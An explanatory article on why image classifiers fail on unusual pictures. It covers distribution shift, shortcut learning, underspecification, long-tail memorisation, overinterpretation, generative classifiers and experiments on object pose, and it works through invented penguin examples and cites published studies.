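# Why image classifiers fail on unusual pictures: viewpoint, occlusion, clutter and the consequences for medical imaging

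## What is an image classifier, and what makes an input unusual?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes an image and returns a score for each label in a list. Given a photograph and the labels "penguin", "duck" and "sweater", it returns three scores, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Biologists use classifiers to identify animals in pictures from wildlife cameras, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans for radiologists. A training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels people have given to a large set of images, so nobody writes the rules by hand.

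On images that resemble the training set, this works very well. Sara Beery, who builds classifiers for wildlife cameras, told students in a 2024 lecture at MIT that simple categorisation is mostly a solved problem, some corner cases aside. In the same lecture she called generalisation beyond the training data one of the biggest open challenges in machine learning. A penguin in a sweater, or a penguin seen from behind, belongs to that second problem. A person reads either picture without effort, and a classifier that is right about thousands of ordinary penguins may still get it wrong. (The penguin is an illustration throughout, not a reported experiment.)

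### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the common format that Birchfield describes in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), each number ranges from 0 to 255. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high therefore consists of 150,528 numbers.

The simplest classifier would multiply each of those numbers by a weight and add up the results, with one set of weights per label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this fails for photographs because brightening a given pixel would always have to make "dog" more likely, or always less likely. What a pixel means depends on the pixels around it, so a neural network first computes features, intermediate numbers that respond to patterns in the image. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and then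 applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Without that step, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Names like "white belly" are a convenient way to refer to features, but training does not assign them, and many features have no clear meaning.

The last layer turns the features into one score $o_i$ for each label $i$, again by a weighted sum. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

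$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{\exp(o_i)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. In an invented example, an ordinary photograph of a penguin scores 4 for "penguin", 2 for "duck" and 1 for "sweater". The probabilities are then 84%, 11% and 4%. If the penguin is wearing a sweater, the scores might be 1.5, 1 and 3, which gives "sweater" 74% and "penguin" 16%.

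Softmax only compares the scores of the labels on the list with one another, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Confidence here means the probability of the highest-scoring label. It measures how far that label's score exceeds the others, so it can be high even on an image unlike anything in training.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For the ordinary penguin above the loss is 0.17, and for the dressed one 1.81. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all $n$ labelled examples as small as possible:

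$$\text{minimise}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's output for image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label and $l$ is the loss. The procedure goes through the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each one, raising the correct label's score and lowering the others in proportion to the probability they wrongly received. It uses the average loss over the training images because the expected loss over every image the classifier might be given can't be computed. This works well when the training images and the later ones come from the same mix, with the same kinds of images in the same proportions. The mix that the training images come from is called the training distribution.

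### ImageNet and three kinds of network

ImageNet has been the best-known training distribution in the field for more than a decade. It held 14,197,122 labelled photographs by August 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition built on a part of it. The 2012 edition has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, plus 50 validation images and 100 test images per class. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) likens the competition to a closed-book exam. The competition's main measures are top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring label is correct, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring.

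ImageNet's organisers sent each class name to image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that the object was in each picture. They encouraged the workers to accept pictures regardless of occlusion (something else covering part of the object) or clutter (other objects around it). But a search for a word returns the pictures that people post and that search engines rank highly, and the object in them tends to be large. On average it fills 35.8% of the image, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older collection. The organisers collected the validation and test images by the same method and split them at random. A high ImageNet score is therefore mostly evidence that a classifier works on images much like those in the training set.

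The first networks to do well on this test were convolutional. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so it looks for the same patterns at every position. If a penguin moves to the left of the frame, the network produces much the same features, shifted left. The design has no comparable way to handle a change in viewpoint, such as when the penguin turns its back.

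A vision transformer has even less built in. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches (196 of them, for a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel patches), turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. In the network's layers, every patch can draw on information from every other patch. An extra entry at the front of the sequence, the class token, gathers a summary of the image, which the final layer uses to compute the label scores. The network has to learn from data which patches are next to each other. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but with 14 million to 300 million images it matched or beat them. The best version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. The design is now used well beyond classification,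 and *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) treats it as a general-purpose architecture for vision.

Both designs originally had a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, remove this restriction. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) presents CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Training raised the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered its similarity to the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture, the user supplies the class names as text, such as "A photo of a penguin", and softmax turns the similarities between the picture and each text into probabilities. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its training images, matching a standard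 convolutional network trained on all of them. The user can change the list of classes, but softmax still makes the probabilities for the listed classes add up to 100%.

### What can shift

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. Two quantities then describe the world a classifier works in:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each kind of image appears, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is to be correct for a given image. A distribution shift is any difference in $P(x,y)$ between training and use.

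In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, give the example of a recognition system that learned on sunny days and has to work on cloudy ones. The penguin in a sweater belongs here, since the picture is rare but the right answer is still "penguin". (That assumes a settled rule for pictures with two nameable things in them. ImageNet gives each image one label, so "sweater" would count as a mistake although there is plainly a sweater in the picture.)

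Classes can also become more or less common while each class still looks the same. This is called label shift, and it means that $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier trained on 1,000 images from each of 1,000 categories, then deployed where the categories are far from equally common. Concept shift is a change in what the label means, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes. The textbook's examples include the names of soft drinks across the United States and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness. If a zoo began labeling its penguin photographs by species instead of as "penguin", that would also be concept shift, because the same photographs would have different labels.

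Real cases mix changes in class frequency with changes in appearance. Each wildlife camera in Beery's work stands in a small habitat with its own species, background and angle, so a new camera changes both how often each class appears and what it looks like.

The standard correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples of the kinds of image that are more common in use than in training. If a kind makes up one in a thousand training examples and one in ten images in use, each example of it can be given a weight of 100. If that kind never occurs in training, the correction fails, because the weight is infinite and there are no examples to apply it to. Theorists are also still working on how to define these shifts. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) measures the change in images with a form of optimal transport, roughly the least total movement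 needed to turn one distribution into the other, and then compares the labels of the images that this procedure pairs up.

### Unusual, corrupted, adversarial, unknown

From here on, an unusual input is an image that shows a class on the list in a way that is rare or absent in the training data. Beery gives the example of raccoons photographed by day. Her training data included some, but the great majority of its raccoon images were taken at night, and accuracy was much lower on the daytime ones.

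A corrupted image shows an ordinary scene, such as a penguin in full view on ice, but noise, blur or heavy compression has damaged the recording. To make an adversarial image, someone searches for a tiny change to the pixels that raises the score of a wrong label, with a limit on how much any one pixel may change. In one teaching example, a classifier labelled a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, then "airliner" with 99% confidence after the addition of noise too faint for a person to see. An image of an unknown class shows something that is not on the classifier's list of labels, such as a puffin when the only birds on the list are penguins and ducks. No label is correct in that case, so the classifier should abstain and pass the image to a person. An unusual input differs from an unknown class because its correct label is on the list.

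In the lecture slides *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Gokhale separates adversarial from natural examples by origin, but the two categories overlap somewhat because the same kind of change can belong to either. For example, a rotation that fools a classifier may come from an attacker who searched for it or from a bird turning round.

### The penguin, taken apart

The sweater covers the plumage, which weakens the features that normally support "penguin", and it adds a knitted texture that supports "sweater". In the invented scores above, covering the plumage lowered "penguin" from 4 to 1.5 and "duck" from 2 to 1, while the knitting raised "sweater" from 1 to 3. With only the plumage covered, "penguin" would still have led with 1.5 against 1 for each of the other labels. With only the knitting added, it would have led with 4 against 3 for "sweater". With both changes, "sweater" comes first.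 The two effects are harder to separate in a real network, because features interact in the layers before the last, but the example shows how two changes that are harmless individually can together cause an error.

From behind, a penguin appears as a dark upright shape with flippers, and its white belly and face are out of view. The change is in pose, the orientation of the object relative to the camera. Nothing has been placed in front of the penguin or added to the scene.

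Photographing a penguin in a living room instead of on ice changes the background but not the bird. The missing ice matters only if the classifier was relying on it as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but fails elsewhere. Gokhale's slides illustrate the reverse case, where the penguin's usual background appears behind another bird. A model learns from mallards on water and penguins on snow, and then labels a mallard on snow "penguin".

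### How one test score hides the failure

Take a test set of 10,000 images in which 97% are typical and 3% unusual. Let the classifier be right on 98% of the typical images and 30% of the unusual ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| Images | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9,700 | 9,506 | 194 |
| Unusual | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,596 | 404 |

Overall accuracy is 96%, which looks excellent. The unusual images are 3% of the test and account for more than half of the mistakes.

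Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to which classifier to prefer. Raising accuracy on the unusual images from 30% to 90% brings the total to 97.8%. Raising accuracy on the typical images from 98% to 99.9%, while leaving the unusual ones at 30%, gives the same total, even though only the first classifier can cope with unusual images.

If the mix changes so that half the images in use are unusual, accuracy falls to 64%, even though the classifier is as accurate on each group as before. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift, in which only the proportions of the groups change, not the groups themselves.

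Separate scores for each group would reveal the problem, but only with enough images per group. If 3% of images are unusual, a class with ImageNet's 50 validation images would contain one or two. Someone also has to think of the groups beforehand. Beery showed her students a Twitter exchange about a robot vacuum cleaner whose makers, after some accidents, had collected a large and varied set of pictures of dog mess. A customer replied that he wished they had done the same for rugs, because his robot treated black stripes as the edge of a cliff.

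## Why does a classifier trained on typical pictures fail on unusual ones?

A penguin detector small enough to work through by hand already shows much of the problem. (All its numbers are invented.) It uses three cues, each of which counts as 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, and adds them up with different weights:

$$s = -2 + 3\,(\text{belly pattern}) + 1\,(\text{body outline}) + 2\,(\text{ice})$$

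The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the score $s$ into the probability that the picture shows a penguin. This is softmax with two labels, where the score for "not a penguin" is fixed at 0.

| Photograph | Score | Probability of "penguin" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical penguin on ice | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| Penguin from behind, on ice | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Penguin in a sweater, indoors | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

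Turning the penguin around and dressing it have the same effect here, because each removes only the belly pattern. The difference between 0.73 and 0.27 therefore comes entirely from the ice. The detector is right about the back view partly because of the ice, and it would get the same view wrong in a living room. It gives an empty ice floe a probability of one half of being a penguin picture.

Suppose that one penguin photograph in a thousand shows the sweater and the rest are typical. The sweater photograph has a large loss of 1.31, but it adds only 0.0013 to the average, while the typical ones add 0.018. Even a perfect score on the sweater photograph would therefore lower the average by at most 0.0013. Raising the score of the typical photographs from 4 to 4.08 would lower it by about the same amount.

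Each training picture changes only the weights of the cues it contains, in proportion to how far the predicted probability is from the right answer. The sweater photograph therefore raises only the outline weight, by about 40 times as much as one typical photograph does (0.73 against 0.018). But the 999 typical photographs together have about 25 times the effect of the sweater photograph, and they raise the outline, belly and ice weights equally. Only pictures with ice but no penguin can lower the ice weight, and the training set may contain few of them.

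This only partly explains why training doesn't remove the error, because a real network has millions of weights and can usually fit unusual photographs as well as typical ones. Researchers have offered four further explanations: shortcuts, underspecification, the long tail and overinterpretation.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images of the same kind accurately. It did no better than guessing on test images where position no longer predicted the label, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

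At least three rules solve the original task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). People assume that shape is the intended rule, but all three fit the training images equally well. They also fit an ordinary test set if it comes from the same distribution. Such a test can show that a network has merely fitted its training images, but not that it has learned a shortcut, because the shortcut works on the test images too.

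Some shortcuts depend on the design of the network. A convolutional network, for instance, could not have used location in the star-and-moon task. Most depend on the data, and many reflect real regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass. The paper expresses doubt that larger datasets alone will remove such cues, and notes that animals use shortcuts too. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to tell colours apart, but they were smelling the paint.

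In photographs, the best-known shortcut is texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the surface patterns of another, and started only from images that all four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) they tested had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

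Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the pictures were hard for people and networks alike, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

Classifiers relied on texture mainly because it was enough to identify most of the pictures. The same team tested a network that could combine evidence only from patches nine pixels wide, so it could not use outlines. It still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which makes texture useless as a cue. The same kind of network, trained and tested on the repainted images, reached only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these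 images did much better, and its share of shape answers on pictures with conflicting shape and texture rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture had not changed, so the preference for texture came largely from the training photographs.

The penguin in a sweater poses much the same conflict as the cat with elephant skin. But these four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

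### Equal scores, different models

In the penguin example, the three cues always occur together in typical photographs, so those photographs determine only the sum of the three weights. Weights of 3, 1 and 2 for belly, outline and ice give a typical penguin a score of 4, and so do weights of 1, 5 and 0 or 5, 0 and 1. But the penguin in the sweater gets a probability of 0.27 with the first set, 0.95 with the second and 0.12 with the third. Photographs of other things narrow the choice of weights, but rarely to a single set.

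D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In their simplest example, a model of an epidemic is fitted to early case numbers. Early growth depends on both the transmission rate and how long people stay infectious, so many pairs of values fit equally well, though some of them lead to peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on an arbitrary starting value.

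They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a model needs the misleading cue to get the best possible score on the training distribution. If a structural conflict were the whole explanation, two models trained in the same way should fail in the same way.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9% top-1 accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on clean images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

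The results on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, are less one-sided. Two copies disagreed on 51% of its images, against 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. A permutation test also indicated that some copies were systematically better than others ($p = 0.002$). But the average was 25.9% and the standard deviation only 0.2 points. All fifty did badly, and almost equally badly. By the researchers' own criterion, most of the drop must then come from something the copies share, such as the data or the architecture, while the seed affects which photographs go wrong. (Some of the extra disagreement is to be expected anyway, since two models that are wrong three times out of four have many wrong labels to disagree about.)

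Training on more data raised accuracy, but copies of the same network still gave different answers. A larger network, first trained on 300 million images, scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 52.0% on ObjectNet. Thirty copies of it that differed only in the last stage of training disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet images.

### Pictures that occur only once

A training set might contain a single penguin in a sweater, or none. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species, in close-up or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the rare ones, known as the "long tail", together make up a sizeable part of the data. In any sample of $n$ images, some subpopulations will have exactly one member.

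Fitting a lone example usually means memorising its label. Feldman measures memorisation by comparing models $h$ trained with and without the example $(x_i, y_i)$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ with } i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ without } i]$$

If the value is high, the other training images were not enough to predict the label. Whether memorising pays depends on where the lone example came from. If its subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all images, another member may well turn up in use, and the memorised label can help. If it is a freak or a labelling mistake, memorising it is useless. A single example can't reveal which of these it is, so a procedure that comes close to the lowest achievable error has to memorise both. In the simplest version of the theory,

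$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of lone examples misfitted}$$

where $\tau_1$ depends on how common the different subpopulations are. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the first. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. Each one that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the error, and a procedure that doesn't fit them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible.

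Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real networks. Removing one image at a time and retraining would take millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that weren't. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. So the memorised images, some of them outliers or mislabelled, contributed more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones.

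They also found 1,298 test images for which exactly one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. In most cases, the two images look alike. This is very direct evidence for the mechanism, though it covers under 3% of the test set.

The theory assumes that a model can't do well on a subpopulation until it has been trained on an example from it. This assumption fails for people, who recognise a penguin in a sweater immediately even if they have never seen one. Feldman notes that subpopulations needn't match human categories and depend on how the learning algorithm represents images. The theory therefore explains why a network does worse on rare kinds of picture, but not why penguins in sweaters should be a separate kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey of this research, adds that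 it is unclear how far some of the theoretical settings behind such results apply to more typical datasets.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model with pictures that combine rare features in new ways. If so, memorising pictures of a dog in a sweater and a penguin on a carpet might help a model recognise a penguin in a sweater.

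### Confident labels from a few pixels

All the cues discussed so far mean something to people, even when a classifier should not rely on them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) describe a failure they call overinterpretation, in which networks confidently label patterns where people recognise almost nothing.

Their method removes pixels from an image step by step, starting with those that matter least to the network's confidence, and stops at the smallest set that still supports the original label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough, on average, to keep the confidence at 99%. One ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classified images reduced to the 5% of pixels that the method ranked highest with 94.8% accuracy, about the same as for whole images.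 Four people who tried to classify such images got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%.

On ImageNet, the network reached 90% confidence with about 9% of an image's pixels on average, mostly those near the borders. These pixels showed the plate and table for a pizza, and the sky for a traffic light.

A network that can classify an image from a few pixels may still use other pixels when it sees the whole image. To address this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the reduced images. On CIFAR-10 these did about as well as networks given whole images, and on ImageNet they reached 71.4% accuracy, against roughly 77% for the original network. The researchers conclude that the patterns are real regularities in the benchmarks. However, a network that saw the whole image had chosen which pixels to keep, so the choice itself may carry information about that network's answer,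 apart from what the pixels show.

The link to actual mistakes is easier to accept, because fewer pixels were enough for a confident label on images the networks got wrong than on images they got right. General overconfidence can't explain this difference, since the networks were less confident overall on the images they got wrong, which would normally mean that more pixels were needed.

### Where the explanations overlap

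Each explanation leads to a different expectation about a penguin in a sweater that a network has labelled "sweater".

| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Knitted texture on other animals also produces "sweater", and copies trained on the same data make the same mistake |
| Underspecification | Copies with equal test scores give different answers |
| Long tail | One or a few training photographs of dressed penguins repair similar pictures and not much else |
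| Overinterpretation | The label stays the same when only a scatter of meaningless pixels is left |

More than one of these can be true of the same network. D'Amour and colleagues point out that copies of a network that differ only in their seed can learn different shortcuts. In Carter and colleagues' pixel experiments, for example, one ResNet-18 classified the reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet-18 trained in the same way classified the same images with only 25.8% accuracy.

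Shortcuts and the long tail are also connected. In the star-and-moon task, a single star in the top left corner would contradict the location rule. But a network that can memorise examples can keep the rule, store that star as an exception, and still have zero training error.

Richer images don't necessarily help, because training often settles on the simplest cue that works, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues photographed the same slices of prostate tissue twice, once in ten infrared bands and once in ordinary colour after staining, and trained a ResNet-50 on each set to find tumours. Test accuracy was 76.4% with infrared and 83.9% with the stain. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, but those for AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks tumour images above the others, do not (83.0% against 90.8%).

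The infrared images did contain the necessary information, since a classifier reached 83.2% when the team trained it on artificial stained images that a second network had made from them. Averaging away all spatial detail, leaving only the overall spectrum, lowered the infrared models' scores by less than half a point and the stained-image models' scores by more than 20. The infrared networks had in effect learned to classify by average colour. Standard methods for making networks more robust did not solve the problem.

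### Is the training objective to blame?

Nearly all the networks above are discriminative. Training rewards them for separating the labels, whatever cues they use. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is a source of shortcuts. If they are right, training on the same images with a different objective should produce fewer shortcuts.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried this. A discriminative classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the image. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, how probable the image would be if the label were $y$, and then chooses by Bayes' rule:

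$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The image experiments used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, the program adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise, once assuming the label is "penguin" and once assuming it is "sweater". It repeats this with 100 different samples of noise. If both labels are equally common, it picks the one with the smaller average error. The knitting would raise the error for "penguin", and the beak and feet would raise it for "sweater", so the beak and feet would affect the result even if the program still picked "sweater".

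A generative model might be expected to do better because typical pictures keep pushing its weights during training. In the penguin detector, a typical photograph with a score of 4 pushes the weights with a strength of 0.018, which would fall to 0.0003 at a score of 8. Once a shortcut has dealt with the typical pictures, they teach the network little else, and it memorises the exceptions. A generative model always has more of the image to account for. Li and colleagues measured the push from common examples on a collection of online comments and found that it soon vanished in the discriminative model but grew slightly in the generative one.

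They compared the two approaches on five benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the kind of bird. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and few of the blond people are men. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images, and the test uses later ones from the region where the model does worst. CivilComments is a text benchmark for spotting toxic comments. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the worst-scoring group for the others. "Best discriminative" is the highest score from standard training or any of three methods meant to counter shortcuts.

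| Benchmark | Standard training, usual data | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, usual data | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier has the best score on shifted data every time, but its margin varies widely. It leads by half a point on CelebA and by about three points on CivilComments, where it does more than ten points worse on ordinary comments.

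The Camelyon17 result is less certain than its size suggests, because scores vary a lot from one training run to the next. Li and colleagues say only that the generative models are "potentially" on a better trend there. A generative model 5.5 times as large did clearly worse on images from the new hospital than the smaller one. Replacing the component that compresses the images raised the score from 90.8% to 93.8%.

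The strongest case, Waterbirds, also needs a qualification, because the standard compression component had learned from extra images. With a simple substitute that used only the benchmark's own pictures, accuracy on the worst group fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still nearly twice the best discriminative result. The diffusion model has 395 million weights and ResNet-50 has 26 million, but size doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. All the models in the main comparison were trained from scratch, whereas in practice people often start from a network trained on ImageNet. In a preliminary test on CelebA, starting from such a network improved the discriminative result but didn't close much of the gap.

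The objective seems to be part of the cause, though how much it matters depends on the data. Li and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one reliable cue, one shortcut and many noisy features. When the reliable cue was consistent, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while the discriminative method needed thousands. When they made the reliable cue four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both usual and shifted data. The generative method favours the cue that agrees most consistently with the label, which may not be the one people have in mind.

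The method is also slow. With 100 noise samples per label, a two-label task takes 200 runs of the network for each picture, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 100,000. Li and colleagues call the current amount of computation impractical. Their image benchmarks vary backgrounds, groups of people, hospitals and regions, but none was designed to test an object seen from an unfamiliar side. Like a classifier, a generative model trained only on the fronts of penguins has no examples of their backs to learn from.

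## How much does an unusual viewpoint hurt recognition?

A photograph of a penguin from behind usually differs from a front view in more than the pose. It may show a different bird, in different light and on different ground, so if a classifier mislabels it, researchers can't tell which change caused the error. They can isolate the effect of viewpoint in two ways. One is to make the pictures with computer graphics, turning an object while everything else stays the same. The other is to photograph real objects and choose the pose, camera position and room at random, so that none of these correlates with the label. Graphics gives tighter control, but photographs are closer to the images classifiers are used on in practice.

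### Turning objects by computer

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about a hundred detailed 3D models and kept the 30 best, each from a different ImageNet class. Most were vehicles, and the rest included a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. They drew the objects against a plain background with a renderer, a program that computes what a camera would record. They then tested the pictures on Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 77.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. It labelled 83.23% of ordinary views of the upright objects correctly, so the pictures' artificial look did not greatly hurt recognition.

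The team then chose poses at random, drawing each of three rotation angles from the full circle. Yaw can turn a standing penguin's back to the camera, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways. The team also randomly varied the object's position in the frame and its distance from the camera. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the pictures correctly, which is the basis for the paper's headline that classifiers fail on 97% of poses.

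The 97% failure rate covers all geometrically possible views, and people photograph very few of these. A random rotation will often put a school bus on its roof or show it from below. The search also varied distance, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera, so some of the failures are pictures of small, distant objects.

A second experiment separates rotation from the rest. The team took 100 poses per object that the network had labelled correctly and changed one quantity at a time, trying 100 random values for each. Changing only the yaw caused an error in 69% of cases for a typical object. The figures for pitch and roll were 83% and 81%. Rotation alone is therefore enough to do most of the damage, even when the object starts at a distance that suits the network. (So is distance alone, at 81%. Moving the object sideways or up and down did less, at 42% and 49%.)

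The smallest tested rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. Most rotations of that size may well be harmless, but some errors occur close to poses that the network classifies correctly.

Two further results support pose as the cause. Changing the lighting shifted accuracy by only a couple of percentage points, and the network was far more accurate across all poses on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side.

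The paper also reports that the failures transfer to other networks. Of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled wrongly with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet got 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong, so its result is weak evidence of a shared weakness. A better test used YOLOv3, an object detector (a program that locates objects in a picture as well as labelling them) trained on a different collection of photographs. Some poses were hard for both networks, since YOLOv3 was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently labelled correctly but on only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently labelled wrongly.

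To check that the problem isn't confined to computer graphics, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, and rendered their own objects in the same poses. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renderings based on photographs that looked unlike ImageNet's. They then filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella. The network recognised all four in their normal positions but mislabelled some frames filmed from odd angles. Retraining on the mislabelled poses fixed the errors for the same objects but helped much less with new ones.

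### Thirty-eight networks, one axis at a time

Four years later, Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the test with 38 newer networks. They rendered 17 objects, turning each one around a single axis at a time without changing its size. Two of the three backgrounds suited the object and the third was plain grey. Every network did worse once the object was more than 10 degrees from upright, with drops of 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and an average drop of 29.5.

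These averages include many easy pictures, since even a 15-degree turn counts as unusual here. Accuracy was lowest for objects turned 90 degrees away from their usual view.

A drop of 30 points is still very far from failure on 97% of poses. Part of the difference is that the earlier search changed rotation, position and distance all at once. Abbas and Deny tested what happens when changes combine, and found that for most networks a simple product predicts the result well:

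$$P(\text{right if rotated and resized}) \approx P(\text{right if rotated}) \times P(\text{right if resized})$$

Rotating objects around all three axes and also changing their size increased the drops in accuracy to between 24.5 and 78.2 points, and even the best network fell to 75% accuracy. Errors from separate changes can compound. If a hypothetical network is right on 60% of rotated objects and 60% of resized ones, and the two effects are independent, it will be right on only 36% of objects with both changes. So a network can look fairly robust in a test that varies one thing and still do badly in use, where several things often vary together, such as when a penguin is both far away and facing the other way.

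They also compared two ways of turning an object. An in-plane rotation turns it like the hand of a clock, so the camera still sees the same side. An out-of-plane rotation hides some surfaces and brings others into view. Both hurt recognition in all the networks, and for most of them out-of-plane rotation was only slightly worse. Hidden parts can't be the whole explanation, because an upside-down bus shows every feature that an upright one does.

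The best networks handled in-plane rotation better. The overall winner, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had trained on 300 million images and on tilted copies of them. It was very robust to tilting the whole picture, but less robust to turning the object out of plane.

Architecture and training objective made little difference. The amount of training data mattered more, but more data did not always help. Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images were among the worst. The best network was trained on 300 million images, and SWAG networks did no better with 3.6 billion images from Instagram.

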